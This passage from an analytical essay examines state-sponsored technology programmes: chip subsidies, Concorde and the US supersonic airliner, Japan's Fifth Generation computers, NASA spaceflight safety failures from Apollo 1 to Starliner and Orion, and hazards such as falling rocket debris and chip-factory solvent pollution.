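China's state funding did build a chip industry. In early 2024 SMIC became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, behind TSMC and Samsung, though with only 6 per cent of the revenue. It also made a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei on older machines, which made production much less efficient. *国家产业投资基金与企业创新* ("National industrial investment funds and corporate innovation"; Zhang and Zheng, 2021) compared listed Chinese companies before and after the Big Fund began, and found that the fund clearly raised both spending on innovation and the results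 of that spending. The gains were mostly at large companies, which had the best chance of raising money without the state.

Whether this was worth $150 billion depends heavily on what China wanted. It looks poor as an investment but better as insurance against American export controls, because a country that might lose access to foreign chips has a use for spare factories. Theft probably accounts for a small part of the total, and money lost in badly chosen projects for much more. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reports that the Big Fund announced a series of share sales in early 2026, including part of its stake in the chip designer Anlogic. China Policy takes the sales as a sign that the era of subsidies is ending, which is hard to reconcile with a third round as large as the first two combined.

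### Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

HSMC stopped because it ran out of money. A government can generally find more, so its weak projects often last longer. People usually explain this by the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of what has already been spent on it. Economists advise ignoring past spending and finishing a project only if the result is worth the remaining cost.

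That advice fails if the estimates are always too low. Suppose an aircraft would be worth $500 million, and its makers say it will cost $400 million. Once they have spent that, they say they need another $400 million. Finishing still looks worthwhile, so the government pays, and then the same thing happens again. Each decision was correct on the figures available, but the government has spent $1.2 billion on something worth $500 million. It could have stopped at the first review if it had noticed that the cost had doubled and assumed the new estimate would double too, to $800 million.

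Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for an estimated £150 million to £170 million. By the mid-1970s they had spent more than £1 billion, although inflation explains part of the rise. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines also dropped out. Only the two countries' state airlines took any of the aircraft, fourteen in total.

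Harold Wilson's government tried to withdraw from Concorde in late 1964, two years into the project. But the treaty had no exit clause. British ministers had wanted it that way because they feared France would drop out. Government lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court of Justice and win perhaps £200 million, more than the original estimate for the whole aircraft, and Wilson's government carried on. When Labour returned to power in 1974, the industry minister, Tony Benn, published the expected losses. He represented a constituency in Bristol, where the British half of the aircraft was built. The two governments agreed to finish the sixteen production aircraft they had already authorised and build no more.

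The United States started its own supersonic airliner program in 1963, largely because of Concorde. Boeing won the design competition, and the government agreed to pay most of the cost of two prototypes, hoping to recover the money from royalties on sales. Sales depended on flying over land, where people would hear the aircraft's sonic booms. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance by having military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

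The Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. President Nixon decided to continue the supersonic airliner programme in 1969 despite sceptical reviews inside the government, and the White House kept one of them secret. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had chaired that review, testified against the aircraft anyway and warned that it would be as loud on takeoff as fifty jumbo jets. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee that water vapour from a fleet of these aircraft could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year.

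The House voted against further money that month, and on 24 March the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. The government had spent roughly $1 billion without producing an aircraft. In May the House tried to revive the project, but Boeing said restarting it would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused.

Congress was probably right to stop funding the supersonic airliner, though not for every reason its members heard. Scientists soon decided that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a bigger threat to ozone than water vapour, but the chemist Harold Johnston published that argument only after the vote, and estimates of the damage have changed a lot since. The commercial case against the aircraft has held up better. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, fuel prices rose sharply, and Concorde found few buyers.

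The American project had many of the features that usually keep a programme alive. The president wanted it, national prestige was at stake, and two foreign rivals, Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner, had already flown. Trade unions lobbied for the jobs in Seattle, where Boeing had already laid off tens of thousands of people. The project still lost in the Senate, though it would have won if three senators had changed sides.

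### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry, which had organised the VLSI chip project, started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year artificial intelligence programme. It aimed to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge, and eventually understand speech and translate. Its researchers based their designs on logical inference, such as deducing from "all dogs are animals" and "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal. The ministry wanted computers with many processors working in parallel, able to make between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second.

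The researchers reached the lower end of that range. But ordinary computers had improved so fast that few customers wanted special machines for AI, and the market for similar American machines had collapsed in 1987. The project kept building its own hardware until it ended, on schedule, in 1992. It cost a little over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. The ministry gave the software away, and a smaller follow-on project adapted it to ordinary computers, which the researchers could have done years earlier.

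The plan had three phases, which gave the ministry two natural points to change course, but it had little reason to do so. It had defined success as a technical target, it judged the results itself, and it did not need anyone to buy the machines. The budget was also small enough that no other ministry or party had much to gain by attacking it.

The United States managed Strategic Computing, its answer to the Japanese project, differently. The Defense Department began the programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. In 1987 a new manager, Jacob Schwartz, took over the office that ran it, cut AI research sharply and moved money towards general-purpose parallel computers. Schwartz had not started the work and lost nothing by ending it. But a manager who is able to stop work may stop the wrong work. The cuts hurt AI, which later became very important, although mostly through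 neural networks, which neither programme had focused on.

### What made stopping possible

The American airliner program ended because its sponsors, the Transportation Department and the president, needed Congress to approve the money every year. But an annual vote is not enough by itself to stop a project. Congress has kept funding the Space Launch System through years of overruns, and the rocket's suppliers are spread over most of the country.

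Two votes in 1993 suggest that spreading jobs across many states does much to protect a project from cancellation. In June the House kept the space station by 216 votes to 215. The station was already expensive, and *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) puts its eventual overrun at more than $5 billion. In October Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, after spending about $2 billion on it. The station had foreign partners and work in many states, while most of the collider's jobs were in Texas. The supersonic airliner also depended heavily on one city. Two or three cases prove little, but contractors advertise how many states they buy from, which suggests they believe in the pattern.

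Projects are also harder to stop when leaving them is expensive. Britain had signed away its right to quit Concorde, while the United States had no partner to compensate if it cancelled its own supersonic airliner. Such treaties make international projects more stable, but the members give up the chance to act on what they learn.

Outside experts made a difference in 1971 because they could reach the people who controlled the money. Garwin did not depend on the programme and could explain the aircraft's noise to senators who would otherwise have heard mostly from the FAA and Boeing. Wuhan's officials had no such critic, and they invested in HSMC, promoted it and judged its progress themselves.

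Stopping is also easier when the person deciding did not make the original choice. In a 1976 experiment the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the decision. The effect may well be stronger among officials in real programmes, because their careers are also at stake.

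A project with a fixed end date can stop without anyone having to admit a mistake. The Fifth Generation project wasted some years on the wrong hardware, but it ended, and it cost much less than Concorde.

After HSMC collapsed, China's planning agency tried to make officials personally answerable, announcing in October 2020 that those who had supported a chip project would be responsible if it caused heavy losses. That should make a district government think harder before it invests. But it also gives an official who has already put billions into a failing factory a good reason to keep it open, at least until they leave the post.

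## Safety inside the programme: crewed spaceflight

NASA pays for its crewed spacecraft and also decides when they are safe enough to fly. No outside regulator can stop a NASA flight, because the FAA licenses only commercial launches. Even for those, the FAA can't yet set safety rules for the people on board. The NASA managers who weigh safety warnings have often promised Congress a launch date. Seventeen people have died in three NASA spacecraft, Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia, and official inquiries reconstructed what engineers knew before each accident and whom they told.

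### The Apollo 1 fire and the Soviet Moon rocket

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket to rehearse a countdown. Technicians sealed the hatch and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. Nearly four hours later a fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and spread through the nylon and Velcro in the cabin. The pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died.

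NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric, an Apollo contractor, warned Joseph Shea, NASA's Apollo spacecraft manager, not to rely on that record, because the first fire might well be fatal. Shea thought NASA had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but conceded there would be trouble if one did. The astronauts had complained about flammable material in the cabin, and Shea had told the company building the spacecraft to deal with it, but plenty remained. NASA planned to launch the crew on 21 February 1967 and had less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline.

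Although NASA appointed the review board for the Apollo 1 fire mostly from its own staff, the board was blunt in its criticism. It found that nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. The precautions for dangerous tests therefore did not apply, and no rescue team was standing by. NASA then fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The next crew flew 21 months after the fire.

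In the same years the Soviet Union was building its own Moon rocket, the N1, with 30 engines in the first stage. To save time and money, the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, decided against a test stand big enough to fire the whole stage on the ground. His deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresensky, argued for one and lost. Engineers couldn't test the engines that would fly, because some of the valves worked only once. They fired two from each batch of six and accepted the other four untested.

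The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had 30 first-stage engines. If each had a 99 per cent chance of working, there was a 74 per cent chance that all of them would work. The N1 could lose a few engines and keep flying, but testing engines singly could not reveal faults that appear only when 30 run side by side. All four launches, from February 1969 to November 1972, failed while the first stage was firing. On the third, the combined exhaust made the rocket roll out of control. On the fourth, a planned shutdown of the six central engines probably caused a pressure surge that burst the fuel lines. NASA test-fired the first stage of every Saturn V, the American Moon rocket, and none of those stages failed in 13 launches.

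The N1 carried no crews, so its failures killed nobody. The Soviet programme started later than Apollo and had less time and money, which explains part of the contrast. But the Soviet government also kept the rocket secret until 1989, so no outsider could ask why it had no test stand, whereas Congress could question NASA in public in 1967.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints. From the second flight, in 1981, technicians sometimes found rings eroded by the gas, though the design allowed no erosion. In late 1982 NASA listed the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. In 1985 gas burned through one ring and damaged the spare behind it. NASA formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, but allowed the booster manager,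 Lawrence Mulloy, to waive the bar, which he did for six flights in a row. The two most senior levels of shuttle management did not know about the bar or the waivers.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, told NASA by telephone that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" replied Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, without the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch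 site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Nobody told the officials who made the final decision about the argument. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986.

The engineers' evidence looked weak that evening partly because they discussed only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission on the accident added the flights without damage, using figures that NASA and Thiokol already had that night. Damage had occurred on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose the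 dividing line after seeing the data, which exaggerates the result a little.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

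The history of rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle launch relied on two solid-fuel boosters.

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. If every flight had the same independent chance of loss, *p*, the chance of no losses would be (1 − *p*)^135, and the chance of exactly one would be 135 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^134. At 1 in 100, these are 26 and 35 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for two or more losses.

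| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Chance that the first 24 flights all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 75% | 62% |

Two losses practically rule out the managers' figure, but they are too few to tell whether the true one was nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. As the last column shows, 24 successes in a row were likely even if the shuttle was very dangerous, so managers could feel safe before Challenger, the 25th flight. NASA's analysts later put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic in the 1980s.

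Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep money coming from Congress, or may have believed their own estimate because they hardly communicated with their engineers. For the main engines alone, managers again estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, while the engineers who reported to them estimated 1 in 300.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Challenger's managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed that the booster joint was an acceptable risk, although many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. She attributed their belief to normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused disaster. Engineers find damage that the design forbids, work out that some margin is left, and record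 the risk as acceptable. The next time, they compare the damage with what they accepted before instead of with the design.

Feynman had described the same thing without naming it. Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that O-ring erosion on an earlier mission had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not crack at all. Standards for the main engines slipped too. NASA at first wanted parts to run without failing on the ground for twice as long as they would fly. After finding cracks in turbine blades, it limited the blades to 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the first cracks had appeared. Then it counted only broken blades as failures, not cracked ones.

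Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was better explained by power. In his view, managers with contracts and careers at stake had overruled engineers who said no. That describes the telephone conference well, because Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept launching in the cold. Vaughan's account better fits the previous four years, when managers waived the rules in writing, flight after flight, without seeming to think they were gambling with lives.

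The idea is also easier to apply after a crash than before one, because new machines never behave exactly as designed and engineers have to accept some surprises. Feynman's appendix suggests asking beforehand whether anyone understands the cause of a surprise well enough to say how bad the damage could be next time, and nobody understood the O-ring damage that well.

If Challenger's managers were reckless, NASA could prevent a similar accident by replacing them, but if Vaughan was right, their successors would make the same mistake.

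### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. NASA's rules prohibited debris from striking the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see foam loss as a matter of repairs between flights. After a piece hit a booster in October 2002, NASA launched the next shuttle without fixing the problem.

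Engineers tried three times to get military pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, cancelled the request when she couldn't find out who formally required it. Without pictures, the engineers used a computer model built from tests with pieces of debris about 400 times smaller. The model predicted serious damage, but they discounted the result because it usually overestimated damage. NASA had promised to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004 and had sent its managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. A long investigation of the foam that had hit the wing would have delayed the flights needed to meet that deadline.

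Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew. When investigators later fired foam at a wing panel, the foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across. They judged that another shuttle, already being prepared for launch, might have reached the crew in time if managers had recognised the damage early.

Vaughan testified to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and its report relies heavily on her explanation. But the report also supports Perrow, because it describes safety staff who lacked the money or rank to resist. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop work at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them.

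### Independent technical authority

The investigators wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control its technical rules, so that a manager who needed a waiver would have to ask someone who was not trying to launch. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA now gives this power to engineering, safety and medical officials who do not report to programme managers. It also has a dissent procedure that lets staff take a disagreement up to the head of the agency.

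Feynman had already found something similar inside the shuttle programme. One group wrote the shuttle's flight software, and a separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would. NASA took any error found at that stage very seriously, and Feynman saw none of the slipping standards that affected the boosters and engines. This is good evidence for independent checking, because the software, boosters and engines all came under the same programme leaders and schedule. But testers can try again more easily after a software failure than after a booster failure.

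Technical authority faced an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the next shuttle flight "no go" because foam could still come off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, saying that waiting would squeeze later flights into too little time. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle landed safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision had heard the objections. But Griffin also ran the agency that wanted to fly, so technical authority was independent of the programme but not of its sponsor.

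Congress also set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968 in response to the Apollo 1 fire. It advises NASA and Congress but can't stop a launch. All nine members resigned in September 2003, after the Columbia investigators criticised the panel for having little influence.

The panel may have more influence now. Artemis III was to be the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. In its report for 2025, the panel concluded that NASA could not safely carry out the mission as then planned, because it combined too many things that nobody had done before. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* notes that NASA announced major changes to Artemis two days later. The landing is now planned for a later mission, in 2028. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, suggested that the timing was a coincidence, so the panel may only have added weight to a change that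 NASA already wanted. The panel also warned that NASA's staff would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. That would leave fewer experienced people to exercise technical authority.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Its thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, in 2019 and 2022, which had no crew. Tests before the 2019 flight had suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than their approved limits. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that, according to NASA's own inquiry, investigators of the early failures had often treated the immediate cause, or recorded an "unexplained anomaly", and stopped there. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight with the overheating unresolved, a pattern very close to the one Vaughan described.

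Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew docked only because four of the thrusters started working again.

For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme's next launch date was less than six months away, which kept its staff in a hurry. In remarks reported by Michigan Public (2026), Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

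NASA then spent the summer arguing about whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in Starliner. Some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, as Columbia's engineers had. Interviewees recalled shouting in meetings. But this time other parts of NASA formally disagreed with the programme's plan, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, and another thruster failed on the way down. One more failure in the same group would have killed anyone on board.

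The Spokesman-Review reports that the safety panel commended that decision. It is the best evidence that the changes after Columbia work. But NASA also had an unusually good alternative, which made it easier to listen to dissenters. SpaceX's capsule could bring the astronauts home, though they had to stay in orbit until March 2025.

Having two suppliers also contributed to the problem. NASA's inquiry listed three root causes: NASA's hands-off oversight early in the programme, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in which the wish for two successful suppliers led people to accept more risk. NASA now concedes that this wish influenced engineering decisions. A sponsor that keeps a second supplier as protection against the first can become reluctant to lose the second.

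NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap until February 2026, 20 months after it happened. Declaring one during the mission would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. Instead, the panel found, staff were unsure who was responsible for the risk. Isaacman said concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the delay. The panel wants NASA to make prompt declarations compulsory, which would take the choice away from people with a reason to avoid declaring a mishap. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that Starliner will fly without a crew in December or January and with a crew no earlier than mid-2028.

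### Orion's heat shield

When the uncrewed Orion capsule returned from its first trip around the Moon in December 2022, chunks of charred material had broken off its heat shield in more than a hundred places. In *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), NASA's inspector general also reported melting in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module.

NASA had already fitted a shield of the same material to the next capsule, which would carry four astronauts. Orion had skipped during re-entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. Engineers found that heat had produced gas inside the shield, and the material was not porous enough to let it out, so pressure built up and cracked the outer layer. NASA kept the shield but planned a smaller skip for Artemis II to reduce the build-up of gas.

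Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the problem, thought the flight was safe but called the shield "deviant", according to a CNN report on AccuWeather. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, did not accept NASA's conclusions. In January 2026 Isaacman invited both to question NASA's experts for more than three hours, but told them at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* The safety panel was also late, and had not yet reviewed the engineering behind the decision when it wrote its report for 2024, which David quotes.

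NASA did postpone Artemis II from late 2024, though, partly because of the heat shield, and the mission flew in April 2026 (*Artemis reentry*, The Space Review). Orion returned safely, and its heat shield had nine damaged areas, compared with 103 after Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*).

The safe landing alone would be weak evidence that NASA was right, just as the 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger were. The damage is more informative, because engineers had predicted that the new route would greatly reduce it but not eliminate it, and NASA (2026) found that the result matched its ground tests. By Feynman's test, this was a better decision than the one to launch Challenger, because NASA had found a cause, changed the route in response and made a prediction that could have failed. Camarda's doubts were still reasonable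 before the flight, since nobody had brought Orion back from the Moon on that route. Later capsules will have a modified shield, so engineers will have to predict the damage again.

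## Hazards that fall on outsiders: falling rockets, chip chemicals and laboratory leaks

The 17 people who died in NASA's spacecraft had volunteered to fly, and engineers had argued about the danger to them. Villagers under a flight path or families whose well is next to a chip factory rarely get that much attention, and most cannot refuse the risk.

### Boosters over inland villages

Rockets drop their boosters and first stages a few minutes after launch. American and European rockets usually drop them in the sea. China built its three older launch sites far inland during the Cold War, for security, and most of its rockets fly east to get a push from the Earth's rotation. A rocket expert told Gan, Xiong and Yee in *Suspected Chinese rocket debris seen falling over village after launch, video shows* that there are always villages under that route.

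Officials can predict roughly where rocket debris will land, so they clear the area. More than 180,000 people had to leave their homes when China launched its first lunar rover in December 2013, according to ABC News' *China's Space Launches Send People Below Running for Cover* (2013). Debris still hit two houses in Hunan province, and the launch centre paid the owners 10,800 and 5,200 yuan, about $2,600 in all. People there had evacuated for 30 launches since 1990. In two reported cases, falling debris had cut high-voltage power lines, which then killed someone.

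A falling rocket's fuel may do more harm than its impact. Many Long March rockets burn unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH), a poison that can cause cancer and be absorbed through the skin. South China Morning Post's *Villagers search for deadly rocket debris* describes the clean-up after the launch of a navigation satellite. Officials in Guizhou province told more than 100,000 people to go outside and watch the sky, then sent farmers into the forest to find the wreckage and carry it out. The farmers got a modest payment and could not refuse. Officials had warned them how dangerous the fuel was, so the planners knew about the hazard and still made outsiders handle it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many fell ill.

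In June 2024 a rocket booster fell beside a Guizhou village, trailing yellow smoke, while children ran away. The state company that built the rocket called the launch a "complete success". Officials had told residents beforehand to leave their homes and had forbidden them to photograph the debris or share videos of it.

The Soviet Union also launched from deep inland, at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Launches there have dropped more than 2,500 tons of debris on the surrounding region, according to MIT Technology Review's *A falling rocket booster just completely flattened a building in China* (2019).

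China opened a coastal launch site on Hainan island in 2016. *New parachute system could ease some of China's rocket-debris issues (video)* (2023) describes a steerable parachute that Chinese engineers tested in 2023 and said would shrink a booster's landing zone by 80 per cent. Landing zones usually cover more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to China Daily, so even the smaller zone would be about twice the size of Paris. Rockets have still fallen near people since these changes. India TV's *Chinese Long March 2D rocket crashes next to residential in Qinghai* (2025) reports a case from October 2025.

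Reusable rockets might help more, because their owners want to recover the boosters. In July 2026 China recovered a first stage after an orbital launch, according to Scientific American's *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (2026). But that rocket flew from Hainan, so the recovery has not yet made inland villages safer.

### The crash at Xichang in 1996

The first Long March 3B took off from the Xichang launch centre in Sichuan province at three in the morning on 15 February 1996, carrying an American-built satellite. It veered off course after two seconds, flew sideways down the valley and 20 seconds later hit a hillside beside the centre's main gate and living quarters. Investigators traced the failure to one bad electrical joint in the guidance system.

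The rocket had a self-destruct system, but the centre disabled it for the first 15 seconds of every flight to protect the launch site. Controllers then had about seven seconds to destroy the rocket away from the buildings, but did not do so.

The government reported 6 dead, 57 injured and more than 80 damaged houses, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*. Many people in the West thought the true death toll was far higher. Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang* suggests hundreds of villagers may have died. Bruce Campbell, an American safety specialist at the launch, had seen a large crowd at the gate the evening before. Another American engineer wrote that every house for several hundred metres had been flattened. Unnamed witnesses described trucks carrying what looked like bodies.

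Chen Lan, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, argues that hundreds of deaths are very unlikely. Mayelin, the only large village close to the crash, probably had 500 to 1,000 residents then. It had about 1,200 by 2007, which is hard to imagine if half the residents had died. The launch centre had been evacuating villages before launches since 1984, and in the 17 years after the crash no relative or rescuer had posted evidence of mass deaths online. Chen's case is stronger because it rests on population records, while the case for hundreds of deaths rests on damaged buildings and a crowd that had hours to leave. The official toll of six could still be too low, because the evacuation was loose enough that two rocket engineers stayed in the living quarters and died.

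Officials had been warned in January 1995, when another rocket from Xichang exploded and its debris killed six people. Because of that accident, the satellite's American builder ordered everyone out of the hotel where its staff were staying before the later launch and sent them behind a mountain, including young Chinese employees who begged to stay and sleep. The crash that followed wrecked the hotel.

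Afterwards the centre moved one village to a site eight kilometres from the pad. From 1998 it told everyone within 2.5 kilometres to leave before a launch, and people up to six kilometres away to gather in open spaces. International insurers had more influence than the villagers. They would not cover the next launch until foreign experts had reviewed the investigation, but their concern was whether the next rocket would work.

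### Rocket stages that fall from orbit

A rocket stage that reaches orbit can come down almost anywhere beneath its path. China's Long March 5B, which launched the main parts of its space station, has no second stage, so its core of about 20 tonnes goes into orbit with the cargo. The engines cannot restart to steer it into an ocean, and air drag brings it down days later. After the July 2022 launch, more than 88 per cent of the world's population lived under the possible path, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2022), an American research organisation. In May 2020, debris from a similar launch landed in a village in Ivory Coast.

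Pardini and Anselmo (2026), in *The risk on the ground and in the airspace*, count no uncontrolled re-entries of objects over ten tonnes from 2010 to 2019 and four from 2020 to 2024, the same as the number of Long March 5B cores that fell in those later years. In 2022, NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, complained that China had not shared specific information about the rocket's path. China Daily (2022) responded by citing observers who called China a responsible actor in space.

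The older American and Soviet records are no better. Skylab, an American space station of about 77 tonnes, scattered debris over Western Australia in 1979. The Soviet station Salyut 7 came down in 1991 and was the last heavier object to fall uncontrolled before the 2020 Chinese stage, according to MPR News' *China says most rocket debris burned up during reentry* (2021). In 1997 a fuel tank from an American Delta 2 rocket landed near Georgetown, Texas, as David notes.

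American rules require a re-entering rocket stage to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting anyone. Byers, Wright and colleagues found in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022) that the US Air Force waived this rule for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018, because compliant rockets would have cost too much. NASA waived it seven times between 2008 and 2018, once for a launch with an estimated risk of 1 in 600, about 17 times the limit.

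The limit applies to one launch at a time, so the risk adds up even if every launch complies. A thousand re-entries that each just met the limit would together have nearly a 10 per cent chance of hurting someone. Byers and colleagues estimated the chance for the rocket bodies that had actually fallen over the previous 30 years. They expected 0.015 casualties for each square metre over which a typical stage spreads dangerous debris. If that area is 10 square metres, the expected number is 0.15 and the chance of at least one casualty is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14 per cent, though nobody reported any in that period.

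The risk has grown quickly since. Pardini and Anselmo put the chance of at least one casualty on the ground in 2024 at 5 to 10 per cent, counting satellites as well as rocket stages. If the yearly risk stayed at that level, the chance of at least one casualty over ten years would be 40 to 65 per cent. They warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Much of this risk falls on countries that launch few rockets or none. Many abandoned stages orbit close to the equator, so a stage is at least three times as likely to re-enter over the latitude of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as over that of Washington, Beijing or Moscow. Poorer people also tend to live in buildings that give less protection.

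Operators steered 53 per cent of re-entering stages in 2024, up from none in 2009, so the practice is clearly affordable for many of them. Private companies now add to the problem. *China Rocket Debris* (David, 2026) reports that Indonesian researchers identified debris on an oil palm plantation as part of a rocket from LandSpace, a Chinese start-up. In the same month, a metal object 11 feet wide turned up in a Minnesota cornfield, and it may also have come from a Chinese rocket (MPR News, *Chinese rocket could be source of debris found in Minnesota field*, 2026).

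### Solvents under Silicon Valley and Taoyuan

Chipmakers use strong solvents to clean silicon wafers. In the 1970s many factories around San Jose, California, stored the used solvent in underground tanks, where nobody could see a leak. In late 1981 Fairchild Semiconductor found that one of its tanks had leaked tens of thousands of gallons and solvent had reached a well supplying drinking water to the Los Paseos neighbourhood. Residents learned about it in early 1982.

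Lorraine Ross, whose baby had been born with a heart defect, began counting similar cases nearby. In 1985 California's health department reported that Los Paseos had about twice the expected rate of miscarriages and three times the expected rate of birth defects. A later study found no such excess in another neighbourhood that had received the same water, and the department concluded that the leak was probably not the cause. The pollution itself was not in dispute. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, has 23 sites on the federal Superfund list of badly polluted places, more than any other American county, and electronics companies caused most of them.

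The American government was never in charge of these factories. It bought every integrated circuit made in 1962, mostly for missiles and Apollo, but only about a third by 1968. By the time of the leak, most chips went to private customers. Separate regulators had no rules for solvent tanks. The county wrote some in 1983, and state and federal laws soon followed.

The American electronics company RCA ran a factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan, from about 1970, and its later owners closed it in 1992. The factory made television parts but used the same kinds of solvent as chip plants, and it poured waste into the ground. Many of its workers were young women who lived in dormitories and drank water from wells on the site. The public learned of the pollution in 1994, and former workers have since linked more than a thousand cases of cancer to the plant. They sued in 2004. In 2018 Taiwan's Supreme Court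 upheld compensation for about 260 of them and sent other claims back to a lower court.

Taiwan's government came much closer to being a sponsor than America's did. It had courted foreign electronics firms with tax breaks, and in 1976 its state laboratory licensed the chipmaking process from RCA that led to TSMC. It did not set up a full environmental agency until 1987, when the factory had been running for about 17 years.

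### Miscarriages among chip workers

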